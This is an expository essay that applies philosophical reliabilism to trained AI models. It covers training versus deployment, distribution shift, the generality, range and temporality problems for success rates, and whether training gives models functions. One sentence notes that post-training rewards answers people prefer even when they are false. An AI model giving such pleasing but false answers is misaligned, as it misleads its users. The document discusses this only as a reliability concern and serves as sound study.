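# Judging whether a trained AI system is reliable: its record in training and its expected performance in use

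## What it means for a trained model to form beliefs reliably

A trained AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, programs that read medical scans and chatbots such as ChatGPT all contain such models. Developers train a model in one setting, and people then rely on it in another, often for questions that nobody put to it during development. One can judge a model by how well it did in training or by how well it is likely to do in use. Philosophers working in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, faced a version of this choice long before there were chatbots. The choice also matters in practice, because a hospital or a software company has to decide whether to trust the model.

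### Training and deployment

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. The developer picks a score that measures how good an output is, runs the model on a batch of cases, and compares its outputs with the right ones. For a spam filter, the cases are emails that people have labelled. For a language model, they are at first stretches of text in which the model has to predict the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the score, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats the process with the next batch. The mix of cases used in training, including how often each kind occurs, is the model's training distribution.

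Large models go through several rounds of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, describes pre-training as the first stage, which covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. In post-training, developers then train the model further on narrower data or reward the outputs they want. Some rewards are for answers that a program can check for correctness, as in mathematics or coding, and others are for answers that people prefer, which are sometimes false. Reliability concerns only the share of answers that are true, so a high training score does not prove that a model is reliable.

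Deployment is the use of a model after its training. The developer connects the model to a chat window, a search tool or some other software, and the model answers users' questions with the parameters it already has. Those parameters usually no longer change. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) explain in *Learning on the Job* that every update needs training equipment, may damage the model's existing abilities, and requires a new cycle of evaluation and safety checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds that a released model's test results, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one specific set of parameters, so if the parameters change, those documents describe a model that is no longer in use.

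Some systems, however, keep changing while in use. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its coding model on data from real use and produces a new version every five hours. Other systems keep the parameters fixed and change what surrounds them. Tablan and colleagues gave a fixed model an external memory and tested it on simulated bank customers' requests. When the memory drew only on whether each attempt had succeeded, the success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it also drew on corrections, the rate rose to 2.6 times. Because the memory changed the model's answers without changing its parameters, one has to judge the whole running system, and the model's record with an empty memory does not automatically apply once the memory is full.

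### Beliefs in a thin sense

A belief-forming disposition is a model's settled tendency to treat certain things as true when given certain inputs. A spam filter that labels an email "spam" treats it as true that the email is spam, and a language model that answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia treats it as true that Canberra is the capital. The definition deliberately does not require the model to have an inner life, or even to store a sentence anywhere.

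There is some evidence that the notion of belief is useful for describing language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is lying in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order the test. They then inferred a single number per case from some of a model's answers, read it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other answers. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models. The result covers only yes-or-no matters, and it concerns coherence, so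 a model whose answers are consistent with each other may still be wrong about whether a patient has kidney disease.

Philosophers dispute whether a trained model really has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that agents built on language models can have beliefs if belief is a matter of dispositions, but perhaps not if belief requires the particular workings of human cognition. Reliability matters either way, because safety depends on a system's effects on people and other systems, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. A false answer can mislead its reader whether or not the model believes it.

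### Process reliabilism

Process reliabilism, which Goldman (1979) set out in *What Is Justified Belief?*, is the philosophical theory closest to how engineers think. In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman reached this view by comparing bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which often lead to error, with good ones, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, which mostly lead to truth. The theory also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who got a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it from far off, because distant glimpses more often lead to mistakes.

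Goldman uses "process" to mean a general type of procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Only a type can have a success rate, such as being right 80% of the time, because a single belief is either true or false. A lucky guess is therefore unjustified even though it is true, and a belief from a good process can be justified even if it is false. How good the process must be is left open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the required success rate below 100% and presumably well above 50%, and reliabilists generally think that the everyday concept of justification is no more exact than that.

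A trained model fits this picture well, since it is a procedure from inputs to outputs that we can run a million times, counting how often the outputs are true. Reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion even when the reasoning itself is good, so Goldman requires only that such processes yield mostly true beliefs when they start from true ones. The same standard should apply to a language model that summarises a document, because if the document is wrong, a faithful summary will be too.

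### Reliability needs a range of cases

Statisticians have a precise form for the success rate. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define a model's accuracy as the probability that it gives the right label to a case drawn at random from a distribution P, which lists the possible cases together with their frequencies. Write d for the disposition, x for an input and y for the right answer. Then

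R(d, P) = the probability that d(x) = y, when (x, y) comes from P.

R(d, P) is the expected share of true beliefs that d yields over P. If the model's answers vary from one run to the next, as those of language models do, R averages over that variation too. If the model sometimes declines to answer, R counts only the cases it does answer. One then also needs to know how many cases it answers, because a model that rarely answers but is always right has a perfect R and is not very useful.

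The formula has two arguments, and people routinely leave out the second, which is the mix of inputs the system receives. Suppose that a program reads chest X-rays and is right on 98% of sharp images and 60% of blurred ones. In a hospital where 90% of images are sharp, R is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 0.94. In a field clinic where only 30% are sharp, it is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.60, or about 0.71. The program's parameters are the same in both places, so its reliability can be stated only for a given mix of images.

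Philosophers also find it hard to say which situations are relevant when judging whether a process is reliable. On the usual view, described in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026), a reliable process produces a high ratio of true to false beliefs "in some relevant domain of ...". The paper gives the example of eyesight, which serves us well but would be unreliable in a world full of mirages and optical illusions.

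### The model's beliefs, the user's reliance and the developer's release

People who discuss whether a model is "justified" or "trustworthy" tend to mix up three questions: whether the model's own beliefs are justified, whether a user is justified in relying on them, and whether the developer should release the model.

Under process reliabilism, a model's own beliefs are justified if the process that produced them is reliable. The model doesn't need any information about its own accuracy. Goldman wanted the theory to cover animals and young children, who have no views about where their beliefs come from, so the theory doesn't require such views from a spam filter either.

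A user, by contrast, has to decide whether to adopt the model's belief. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends reliabilism to this case, arguing that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. Durán also shows how easy it is to misjudge reliability. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a model on some 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The model scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well it distinguished the groups. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the model had picked up some real pattern in the photos. Durán denies that this justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of their face.

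Part of the trouble is that the share of "criminal" verdicts that are true depends on how common criminals are in the group being judged. The measure is not quite a share of right answers, though Durán reads it as about 95%, so suppose, generously, that the model is right about 95% of the people in each group. About 92% of its "criminal" verdicts are then true among the photos, but only about 16% are true in a town where one person in a hundred is a criminal. R is 0.95 in both places. A user who sees a "criminal" verdict needs to know the share of such verdicts that are true, which R does not give. Durán goes further, arguing that predictive accuracy alone is not enough and that confidence in an algorithm also has to rest on things outside it, such as sound scientific practice and expert scrutiny.

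Users also have their own evidence, which can count against a model that is in fact reliable. Goldman imagines a man, Jones, whose memories from the age of seven are sound, but whose parents tell him, with apparent good authority, that almost all of them are mistaken. Goldman holds that Jones is not justified if he keeps trusting those memories. A doctor who has had a credible warning about a scan-reading program is in much the same position, even if the warning later turns out to be wrong.

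The developer is deciding whether to release the model, so the benefits and harms of its answers matter. Suppose each true answer brings a benefit b, each false one does harm c, and withholding the model does neither. Release then does more good than harm only if R is greater than c / (b + c). If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, R must exceed 50%; if it does nine times as much harm, R must exceed 90%. This calculation omits, among other things, how people use the model's answers and what safeguards surround it. Grote and colleagues point out that people usually make the final decision with other evidence at hand, so they need not repeat the model's errors. Developers also add safeguards around a model, as a later update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes, and may reasonably release a model with safeguards that they would not release without them.

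### Two norms

P_train is the training distribution, and P_use is the mix of cases in deployment. The retrospective norm is to judge a disposition by its performance in the setting that shaped it, R(d, P_train). The prospective norm is to judge it by its expected performance where people will use it, which is the expected value of R(d, P_use).

The word "expected" is there because nobody knows P_use exactly in advance. Suppose the X-ray program's training images had the hospital's mix, and the buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the program will go to a hospital with that mix and a 20% chance that it will go to the field clinic. The retrospective figure is 0.94, and the prospective figure is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.71, or just under 0.90. If a false reading does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the program narrowly passes on the retrospective norm and narrowly fails on the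 prospective one.

When training and use are alike, P_train and P_use are the same distribution, so the two norms give the same number. The two numbers stay close if the settings differ only slightly. For a model that answers every case, shifting 5% of the probability from some cases to others changes R by at most five percentage points.

In his classic statement of reliabilism, Goldman noted that a "tendency" to produce true beliefs could mean how often a process succeeds in the actual long run, or how often it would succeed in other circumstances that might realistically have arisen. He deliberately left the point vague because people ordinarily assume that the success rate they have observed will roughly repeat itself in both. That assumption is fair for human eyesight, which most people use on much the same kinds of object from one year to the next. It needs to be checked for a model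 whose parameters are fixed while the questions people ask it keep changing.

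## Which cases and which period count towards reliability

A success rate always belongs to some type of process, over some set of inputs, during some period. Goldman's early statement of reliabilism leaves all three unspecified, and critics have raised a separate problem about each. The generality problem is how to decide which type of process to rate, the range problem is how to decide which inputs to count, and the temporality problem is how to decide which period to count. A buyer who reads that a model is "94% accurate" can't learn much from the figure without knowing all three.

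### Which type of process

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes a case in which Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The process in Smith's eyes and brain belongs to many types at once. Smith is forming a belief by sight and using the shape of a leaf to identify a tree. Smith is also identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane, which sounds very unreliable when described that way. Since the types differ widely in reliability, we can't use reliabilism to assess Smith's belief until we pick one.

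Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution. There must be a general rule for picking the type, the rule must give plausible verdicts, and it must not build the verdict into the choice of type. A theory with only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would give plausible verdicts, but reliability would play no real part in it. Conee and Feldman think the prospects of meeting all three conditions are "worse than bleak".

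A rule for choosing the type of process can make the type too narrow or too broad. If the type has only one instance, it is perfectly reliable when the belief is true and perfectly unreliable when it is false, so every true belief comes out justified. If the type is as broad as "inferring", good and bad inferences count as equally reliable. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, tries to avoid both problems by looking at the function that the mind carries out, meaning the rule that leads from features of the input to a particular belief. For example, someone who recognises maples by shape and colour, ignoring the roughness of the bark, has a habit that can be stated as such a rule, and this habit defines the type.

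A trained model's parameters fix its function, so Alston's proposal seems easier to apply to a model than to a person. But a chatbot's parameters fix a single function that covers sums, questions about medicines and requests for poems. If that whole function is the type, an answer about a drug dose gets the same grade as an answer about the capital of Australia. To grade them separately, someone has to divide the function, and the parameters give no obvious way to do so.

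Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that a single event can complete several processes of different lengths. For example, a traveller from Michigan who arrives at a friend's flat in New York completes both a walk from the subway and a journey of several hundred miles. If the traveller is good at finding the way around Manhattan but bad at catching planes, the walk is a reliable process and the whole journey is not.

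In Weatherson's harder case, someone trusts a device without having checked it. The person reads the display, believes it, and concludes that the device was right this time. If the device is in fact reliable, every step looks reliable, yet the person has checked the device only by trusting it. A company that graded a chatbot's answers by asking the same chatbot would build a track record in much the same way. This problem, which is about how far back a process begins, is easy to confuse with the temporality problem, which is about which months or years the results should come from.

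### Over which inputs

Conee and Feldman say reliabilists have a second task, which is to specify the situations in which a process must be reliable. For their own purposes, they borrow Alston's answer. Alston calls a process reliable if it would yield mostly true beliefs over a wide range of "situations of the sort we typically encounter". For example, a wrong reading on the sun would not count against a thermometer. Alston accepts that the boundary between typical and unusual situations is rough, and that new technology can move it by making an unusual situation typical.

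Many reliabilists have assumed a wider range, in which every use of the process in the actual world counts. Image-recognition models provide an argument against any range that wide. A user who cannot see the picture might read the model's output, "this picture contains a dog", and believe it.

1. The user's process is the same for every picture, namely believing what the model outputs.
2. Over all possible pictures, the model is mostly wrong.
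3. Some of the beliefs that users form in this way are justified.
4. So the success rate that matters for justification is the rate over a smaller range, made up of cases similar to the one at hand.

Several kinds of evidence support the second premise. Most possible grids of pixel values look like static, and a model that has to choose between dogs, buses and teapots gets all of those wrong. This part of the premise would not apply to a model that could answer "this is only noise". Tiny alterations to an ordinary photograph can also mislead a model, and one model mistook a yellow bus for an ostrich after such a change. Models also make mistakes on realistic pictures. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues showed an image model vehicles at many different angles. It classified the usual poses perfectly but misclassified 97% of the possible poses, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough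 and an overturned fire engine for a bobsled. The 97% figure gives every angle equal weight, so it does not estimate how often the model would fail on a road, where overturned buses are rare. It also describes only one model of its time.

The third premise is easier to resist. The argument for it is that models often do better than people within a narrow domain, such as pricing the kinds of houses they were trained on, and it would be odd if nobody could ever be justified in believing their outputs. But a sceptic can reply that the users who seem justified have some reason to think their case is an ordinary one. In that case the user's background knowledge justifies the belief, and the process of believing the output may justify nothing on its own.

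One can also object to the first premise. Perhaps the process to rate is "believing the model about upright vehicles", which is reliable over all its instances, so the range needs no restriction. But a user who sees only the output has the same evidence and goes through the same mental steps whether the bus is upright or overturned, so nothing in the user's thinking picks out the narrower type. One could instead define the type by every fact that affects the success rate, whether or not the user notices it, and the philosopher James Beebe has proposed something similar. Dutant and Olsson prove in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that this proposal either gives no definite answer or counts a belief as reliably formed exactly when it is true.

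To see how the collapse happens, suppose someone multiplies two positive whole numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer for one in a hundred pairs of numbers up to ten and one in four pairs up to two. If the only pair is 2 and 2, it is always right. If we are allowed to use facts about success to define the type, we can narrow it to the cases where the method happens to be right.

The reply works for users who see only the output, but not for a radiologist who can see that a scan is blurred and therefore trusts the program less, because the radiologist really is using a narrower process. Choosing a narrower type gives the same success rate as choosing a narrower range. For the X-ray program, "believing the program about sharp images" has a success rate of 98%, and so does "believing the program" when only sharp images are counted. The difference matters to a theory of justification,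 but a hospital can use either description.

### Testing the idea of a similar case

If only similar cases count, one needs a way to tell which cases are similar. One suggestion is to measure the distance between two inputs, x and x′, by adding up their differences on each variable:

D(x, x′) = the sum over all variables k of |x_k − x′_k| / s_k,

where s_k is the typical spread of variable k. The division stops a gap in income, which runs into thousands, from swamping a gap in age. The range then contains the plausible inputs within a certain distance. The suggestion also restricts the range by content. To grade the belief that there is a hammer in a picture, one counts the cases where the model answers "hammer" and the cases where there really is a hammer, so that misses count as well as false alarms. This second restriction is sensible, because an image model may be good at hammers and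 bad at printers.

Measuring reliability over similar cases sometimes gives believable results. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that infer a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were around 99% accurate for light-skinned men, but the worst was only about 65% accurate for dark-skinned women. Counting only similar faces rates the results for these two groups differently, as it should, whereas an average over everybody would rate them the same.

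Similarity is much less useful for deciding how similar cases must be to count. Suppose a model recognises a bus that tilts by up to 20 degrees either way and fails at every greater tilt. For an upright bus, the model's success rate is 100% if the range covers tilts of up to 20 degrees, 50% if it covers up to 40 degrees, and 11% if it covers every angle. Similarity alone gives no reason to prefer any of these ranges. Defenders of local reliability want a range that is reasonably large but not too large, and they accept that choosing one involves a trade-off.

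A more serious difficulty is that R depends on how often each case occurs, and distance does not determine that. A photograph that an attacker has invisibly altered is closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than a second photograph taken one step to the left. The altered photographs therefore fall within the range, but it is unclear how much they should count. Allowing only "plausible" inputs helps, but an input is plausible when the model is likely to meet it, so this test depends on the conditions of use again. Local success can also be a matter of luck. Defenders add that it must be non-accidental, but they do not yet have an account of what makes it so. A related proposal, from Peter Graham, counts only the normal conditions in which a process acquired its function.

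Dusi, in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, rates each process relative to an environment instead of seeking a single correct range. The main example is a shortcut for judging which of two companies is more creditworthy. It ranks clues by how well they predict creditworthiness, then decides by the first clue on which the companies differ and ignores the rest. If the clues deserve weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the shortcut agrees with a full weighing, because the last three add up to only 7/8 and can't outweigh the first. If the weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the last two add up to 1.4 and can outweigh the first, so the shortcut can go wrong. The shortcut is therefore reliable in the first environment but may not be in the second.

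Dusi adds that conditions must be normal, to rule out cases such as a guardian angel who secretly makes a bad method succeed. For a trained model, this amounts to insisting that P be specified in R(d, P). It does not settle which environment a particular user is in, but one can investigate that.

### Over which stretch of time

Even with the type and the inputs settled, the success rate may change from year to year. Storm forecasting has improved with better instruments and could get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. *The reliability problem for reliabilism* (Frise, 2017) argues that reliabilists have almost never said which years count. Goldman once imagined that a benevolent demon would soon start making wishes come true, and took this to make wishful thinking reliable. This suggests that some future successes count, but it is unclear whether all of them do. Frise sets out five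 possible accounts of which years count.

- On Enduring Reliability, a process is reliable if its record to date is good enough at every moment from its first output onwards, including all future moments.
- On Opportune Reliability, it is reliable if its record up to one special moment is good enough. That moment may be fairly soon, or it may be when the process produces its last output ever.
- On Period Reliability, it is reliable if its outputs between two fixed dates are good enough.
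- On Historical Reliability, it is reliable at a given time if its record up to that time is good enough.
- On Proximate Reliability, it is reliable at a given time if its outputs near that time are good enough.

Enduring, Opportune and Period Reliability are static: a process is either always reliable or never reliable. On the other two accounts, a process can be reliable in May and unreliable in June. For simplicity, Frise sets the threshold for "good enough" at slightly more than one true belief for each false one, so a process that is right exactly half the time does not meet it.

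Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts a month, and for ten months 90% of them are right. Then something in the world changes, and from month 11 only 30% are right. At the end of month 15 the model's overall record is still 70% (9,000 + 1,500 = 10,500 correct forecasts out of 15,000). The record falls to 50% by the end of month 30 (15,000 out of 30,000) and to 45% by the end of month 40, when the model's owner retires it. The accounts then imply the following verdicts on the model in three different months.

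| Account | Outputs that count | Month 5 | Month 15 | Month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduring | The record at the end of every month up to 40 | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Opportune | All outputs up to month 40 (45% right) | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Opportune | All outputs up to month 15 (70% right) | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| Period | Months 1 to 12 (80% right) | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
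| Period | Months 11 to 40 (30% right) | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Historical | All outputs up to the month in question | Reliable (90%) | Reliable (70%) | Unreliable (50%) |
| Proximate | The month in question and two on either side | Reliable (90%) | Unreliable (30%) | Unreliable (30%) |

The Enduring account has the strangest consequence, since whether the model was reliable in month one can depend on whether its owner keeps it for a thirtieth month. If the owner retires it at the end of month 29, it was reliable throughout, because its record never fell below 50.7%. With one more month of use, it was never reliable, even in month one, when nine forecasts in ten were right. The account is even stricter if the record is checked after every forecast. A model that stayed 90% right forever, with its errors falling at random, would have a 20% chance of failing, because a wrong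 first answer puts the record at zero.

Opportune and Period Reliability can give any verdict, depending on the dates chosen. The Historical account responds slowly to change, so the model still counts as reliable for nineteen months after it stops being useful. The Proximate account responds quickly, but "near" is vague, and a window with two months on either side includes months that have not happened yet.

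The two dynamic accounts also need a rule for beliefs formed before a process's reliability changed. On the Historical account, the model becomes unreliable in month 30, and the rule must settle whether a forecast from month 5 then loses its justification. Frise considers a rule on which it does and another on which a belief keeps the status it had when it was formed, and finds that neither rescues reliabilism.

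### Frise's three objections

Frise calls the first objection the unnatural deduction problem. Nearly everyone agrees that a guess is unjustified. If reliabilism is true, guessing must therefore be unreliable, so most guesses during the relevant period must be false. But our distant ancestors might have taken in information through their senses before they had conscious access to it. Their guesses would then have drawn on that information and mostly been right, and there might have been enough of them to outnumber all the false guesses made since. If the relevant period includes the distant past, a reliabilist could deduce that this never happened just from the fact that guesses are unjustified, but nobody can learn about prehistory that way.

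The same argument works for the future. Suppose that most people will one day live in a machine that feeds them a pleasant false reality, so that perception produces more false beliefs than true ones overall. If future outputs count and perception justifies our beliefs now, we could deduce that this will not happen. Frise considers it arbitrary to avoid this result by counting only a short period around the present, since people at other times could then make equally odd deductions about us. *About Time (and Place and Memory)* argues that the future cannot justify present beliefs, and then extends the argument to the past. Nobody is justified in believing something today because they will learn it tomorrow. If the past and the future do not differ in any relevant way, the past cannot directly justify anything either, and only the present can. The extension to the past is much more controversial,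 because the past, unlike the future, causes our present beliefs.

The difference-maker problem is about single beliefs. At the end of month 30, the forecasting model has been right 15,000 times and wrong 15,000 times. If one more of those 30,000 forecasts had been correct, the model would have passed the threshold for reliability, and on the Historical account all its forecasts would have been justified at that point. It seems wrong for the justification of them all to depend on one forecast about, say, the price of wheat. Worse, that forecast would itself be justified because it happened to be true, whereas a lucky guess is supposed to be unjustified.

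The instability problem follows from this one and affects the dynamic accounts. If the model's next forecasts are alternately right and wrong, its record keeps rising above 50% and falling back to 50%. On the Historical account, its forecasts gain justification with each rise and lose it with each fall, although neither the model nor its users have noticeably changed. According to Frise, a vague bar does not help much, because a process could still move back and forth across the edge of the vague zone, clearly good enough at one moment and borderline at the next.

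### What reliabilists can reply

Tolly (2019) argues in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* that reliabilists have principled and reasonable periods to choose from. On Tolly's view, the versions of Frise's argument that avoid this reply either rest on premises nobody has given good reason to accept or reopen older disputes about reliabilism. The second charge has some merit, since the story about the ancestors resembles an old objection about a clairvoyant whose hunches are reliable but seem unjustified, and the machine case resembles one about people whom a demon deceives. Frise admits the likeness but thinks the new cases are harder to dismiss because they could be true of our own world.

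A more radical reply, from Alston, is that reliability is a propensity, a disposition to succeed in suitable conditions, rather than a track record. A rubber band is elastic even if nobody ever stretches it, and a new thermometer may be perfectly reliable before anyone uses it. Counting successes is the most direct way to find out how reliable something is, but the count is only evidence. On this view, one more correct forecast in month 30 would slightly change our estimate of the model's reliability, but not the reliability itself.

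Frise answers that a propensity has to consist in something. If it consists in how often the process would succeed across a set of possible worlds that includes ours, the unknown past and future of our world again affect the verdict, and a single belief in one of those worlds could still change it. If it is instead a basic logical relation between evidence and belief, no outcome could change the verdict, but we would need some way to estimate how strong the relation is. If we used past performance for that, we would have to choose which period to use.

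This answer is weaker than it looks for a trained model. R(d, P) is a probability under a stated mix of cases, not a tally of actual outputs, so no single output can change it. A forecaster may also use results from the past three months as a rough guide to its value because such results have predicted the next month well, without holding that those three months define reliability. The problem of unnatural deductions is smaller too, because a claim about success under present conditions implies nothing about prehistory.

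Someone still has to choose P. Alston's "typical" situations change over time, and for the forecasting model they changed in month 11. With its parameters fixed, the model has a propensity to be right 90% of the time in the old conditions and 30% of the time in the new ones, so its reliability depends on which conditions count.

Others would change the theory of justification itself. Beddor surveys recent theories that combine reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that justification depends on the believer's evidence. These theories may handle the clairvoyant case better, but if they still require a reliable process, we still have to decide which period counts.

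### Which objections matter for a release decision

Someone deciding whether to release or withdraw a model does not need to define justification, which removes much of the difficulty. Suppose each correct forecast gains one unit and each wrong one loses one unit. A model with 500 correct forecasts out of 1,000 gains nothing, and one with 501 gains two units. A single forecast can therefore change the decision only when the choice makes little difference. The difference-maker problem returns if a contract or a regulator sets a hard pass mark, because one test question can then keep a product off the market.

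Instability becomes a practical matter. Switching a model off and on every few days would annoy its users, so an owner might withdraw it when its success rate falls below 50% and restore it only when the rate is back above 60%. Unnatural deductions are not much of a danger either, because a sensible owner uses evidence about future conditions to judge the model and does not infer those conditions from the model's good standing. But people do sometimes make the related mistake of reasoning that a model with a certificate must be reliable, and that nothing important can therefore have changed since the tests.

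The generality and range problems remain as a practical question about the reference class, the set of cases used to calculate a success rate. An owner can calculate as many rates as the data allow, and can release the X-ray program for sharp images while withholding it for blurred ones. But a scan may be blurred, come from a new machine and show a child's chest, and the program may have a different success rate for each of those groups. The group that combines all three may contain only a handful of past cases. The owner then has to balance how closely a group matches the scan against how many cases it contains, and no theory of justification determines the right balance.

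The temporality problem matters most. By the end of month 15, the forecasting model has earned 6,000 units, and its record of 70% looks respectable. If the new conditions last, it will lose 400 units in month 16. The owner keeps the past earnings whether or not the model is withdrawn, so they are no reason to keep it running. An owner who waited for the record to fall to 50% would withdraw the model at the end of month 30, after it had lost all 8,000 units it earned in its first ten months.

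A short recent window is a better guide, but it would not have helped at the end of month 10, because the model had been right 90% of the time over the past month, the past quarter and its whole history. To foresee the trouble, the owner would have needed some information about month 11.

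## Judging a model by the record under which it was trained

At the end of month 10, the forecasting model's owner had only its good record to judge it by. The two versions of the retrospective norm give different reasons for trusting a model with such a record. On the evidential version, past success is evidence that the model's belief-forming disposition is reliable. On the constitutive version, the history is part of what makes the disposition trustworthy, just as a banknote is genuine only if a central bank issued it.

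The two versions agree about most real models, but they disagree when two models have the same parameters and different histories. On the evidential version, once we know that the parameters are the same, anything we learn about one model applies to the other. On the constitutive version, one may be trustworthy and the other not.

### Functions that come from past success

Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, gives a detailed account of the constitutive kind, though it is about living believers, not software. Proper functionalism is a theory of warrant, Graham's word for whatever makes a belief a good route to truth and knowledge. The theory relies on etiological functions. A trait's etiological function is what the trait is for, given the past effects that explain why it exists.

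Suppose some beetles on brown trees are green and others are brown. Birds spot and eat more of the green ones, so the brown ones leave more offspring, and eventually all the beetles are brown. The function of the brown colour is camouflage, because today's beetles have that colour as a result of it hiding earlier beetles from birds. An effect that plays no part in such an explanation is not a function, even if it occurs regularly. For example, a heart makes a noise with every beat, but its function is to pump blood.

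A trait can have a function without performing it. A diseased heart fails because it is malfunctioning, whereas a healthy heart removed from the chest may beat normally but pump no blood. Graham therefore distinguishes normal functioning from normal conditions. A trait functions normally when it works in the way that produced the useful effect in the past. Normal conditions are the circumstances in which working that way produced the effect, and relevantly similar ones.

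Anyone who runs a model can use this distinction to decide whether a fresh copy of the file will fix a failure. If a faulty disk has altered some of the X-ray program's parameters, the program is malfunctioning and a fresh copy will fix it. But the program may also fail because the hospital has bought a new make of scanner. In that case it is working exactly as it did in training, so a fresh copy will fail in the same way.

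Graham's argument about belief then runs as follows.

1. Some ways of forming beliefs exist because they produced true beliefs, and they would not have lasted if they had done so only now and then. Their function is to form true beliefs reliably.
2. A process with this function must have been reliable in the conditions in which it acquired the function. Otherwise it would not have the function.
3. For such a process, normal functioning simply is the way of working that reliably produced true beliefs in those conditions.
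4. A belief from a process that is working normally therefore meets a standard that nobody can define without mentioning reliable success.
5. Meeting this standard gives the belief some warrant, even when conditions are no longer normal.

Because of the word "reliably" in its first step, Graham's argument does not cover a way of forming beliefs that owes its survival to rare successes. A heart has to pump nearly every time, but the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg even though perhaps one in a billion succeeds. Some ways of forming beliefs might be like sperm in this respect. An animal that takes every rustle for a predator is usually wrong, but it may still outlive one that waits to be sure.

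### Warrant outside normal conditions

The argument is meant to solve the new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen raised against reliabilism in 1984. In Graham's version, aliens kidnap an ordinary person, keep the brain alive in a vat and feed it signals from a computer. The victim seems to see streets and trees, and nearly all the resulting beliefs are false. Under simple reliabilism, a belief is justified only if the process that produced it is reliable where the believer actually is, so these beliefs are unjustified. Yet the victim is thinking as carefully as before, and the beliefs seem as justified as anyone else's.

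Reliabilists often reply that the victim's perception would be reliable in normal conditions. A critic can answer that this would make the beliefs justified in normal conditions, but not in the vat. Graham tries to answer this objection with the third and fourth steps. In the vat, the victim's perception is working in the same way that reliably led to truth in the past, and that past success is why people have perception. So the victim already meets a standard related to truth.

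Warrant in this sense is appealing as an assessment of the victim, who has done nothing wrong, but it is no use to someone deciding whether to believe the victim's reports about the street. Graham allows for this by distinguishing five grades of warrant, each adding a condition to the one before. The table applies them to the forecasting model, which was right 90% of the time for ten months and 30% of the time after that. The table is based on the generous assumptions that training gave the model the function of forecasting truly and reliably, and that the first ten months were normal conditions.

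| Grade | What it requires | Forecasts in month 5 | Forecasts in month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The process has the function of forming true beliefs reliably and is working normally | All | All |
| 2 | Conditions are also normal | All | None |
| 3 | The belief is also true because the process worked normally | At most the 90% that are true | None |
| 4 | The process would also not easily have produced a false belief in the circumstances | Perhaps some of those | None |
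| 5 | The belief is also true in every possible world where the process produces it | Probably none | None |

In month 15 the model is in much the same position as the victim in the vat. It still works as it always did, so its forecasts keep the lowest grade of warrant even though 70% of them are false. That grade is an assessment of the model's own beliefs. A user deciding whether to rely on a forecast needs at least the second grade, which depends on present conditions, and no fact about training can establish what those conditions are.

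It is also unclear whether normal conditions include only the kinds of case a program meets or also how often each kind occurs. Every kind of image at the field clinic occurred in the X-ray program's training, but the program does much worse there because far more of the images are blurred. Conditions at the clinic are abnormal if frequencies count, but if only the kinds count, a program can work normally in normal conditions and still do much worse than its record. Graham's definition refers to similar circumstances, which fits either reading.

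### What training selects for

Graham's steps apply to a trained model only if training can give it functions, in particular the function of forming true beliefs. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that training creates functions because it preserves combinations of parameters that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. A feature of the finished network is therefore there because of what it did, and its function is to bring about the effect that made training preserve it. These functions remain after the developer freezes the parameters, because they depend on how the network came about.

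Butlin admits that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, partly because networks do not have offspring. The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed a theory of functions that does not require offspring. On this theory, when some neurons in a brain survive because of what they do while others die off, the survivors gain functions. But the theory still requires selection among competing variants, and it is debatable whether small adjustments to a single network count as such selection.

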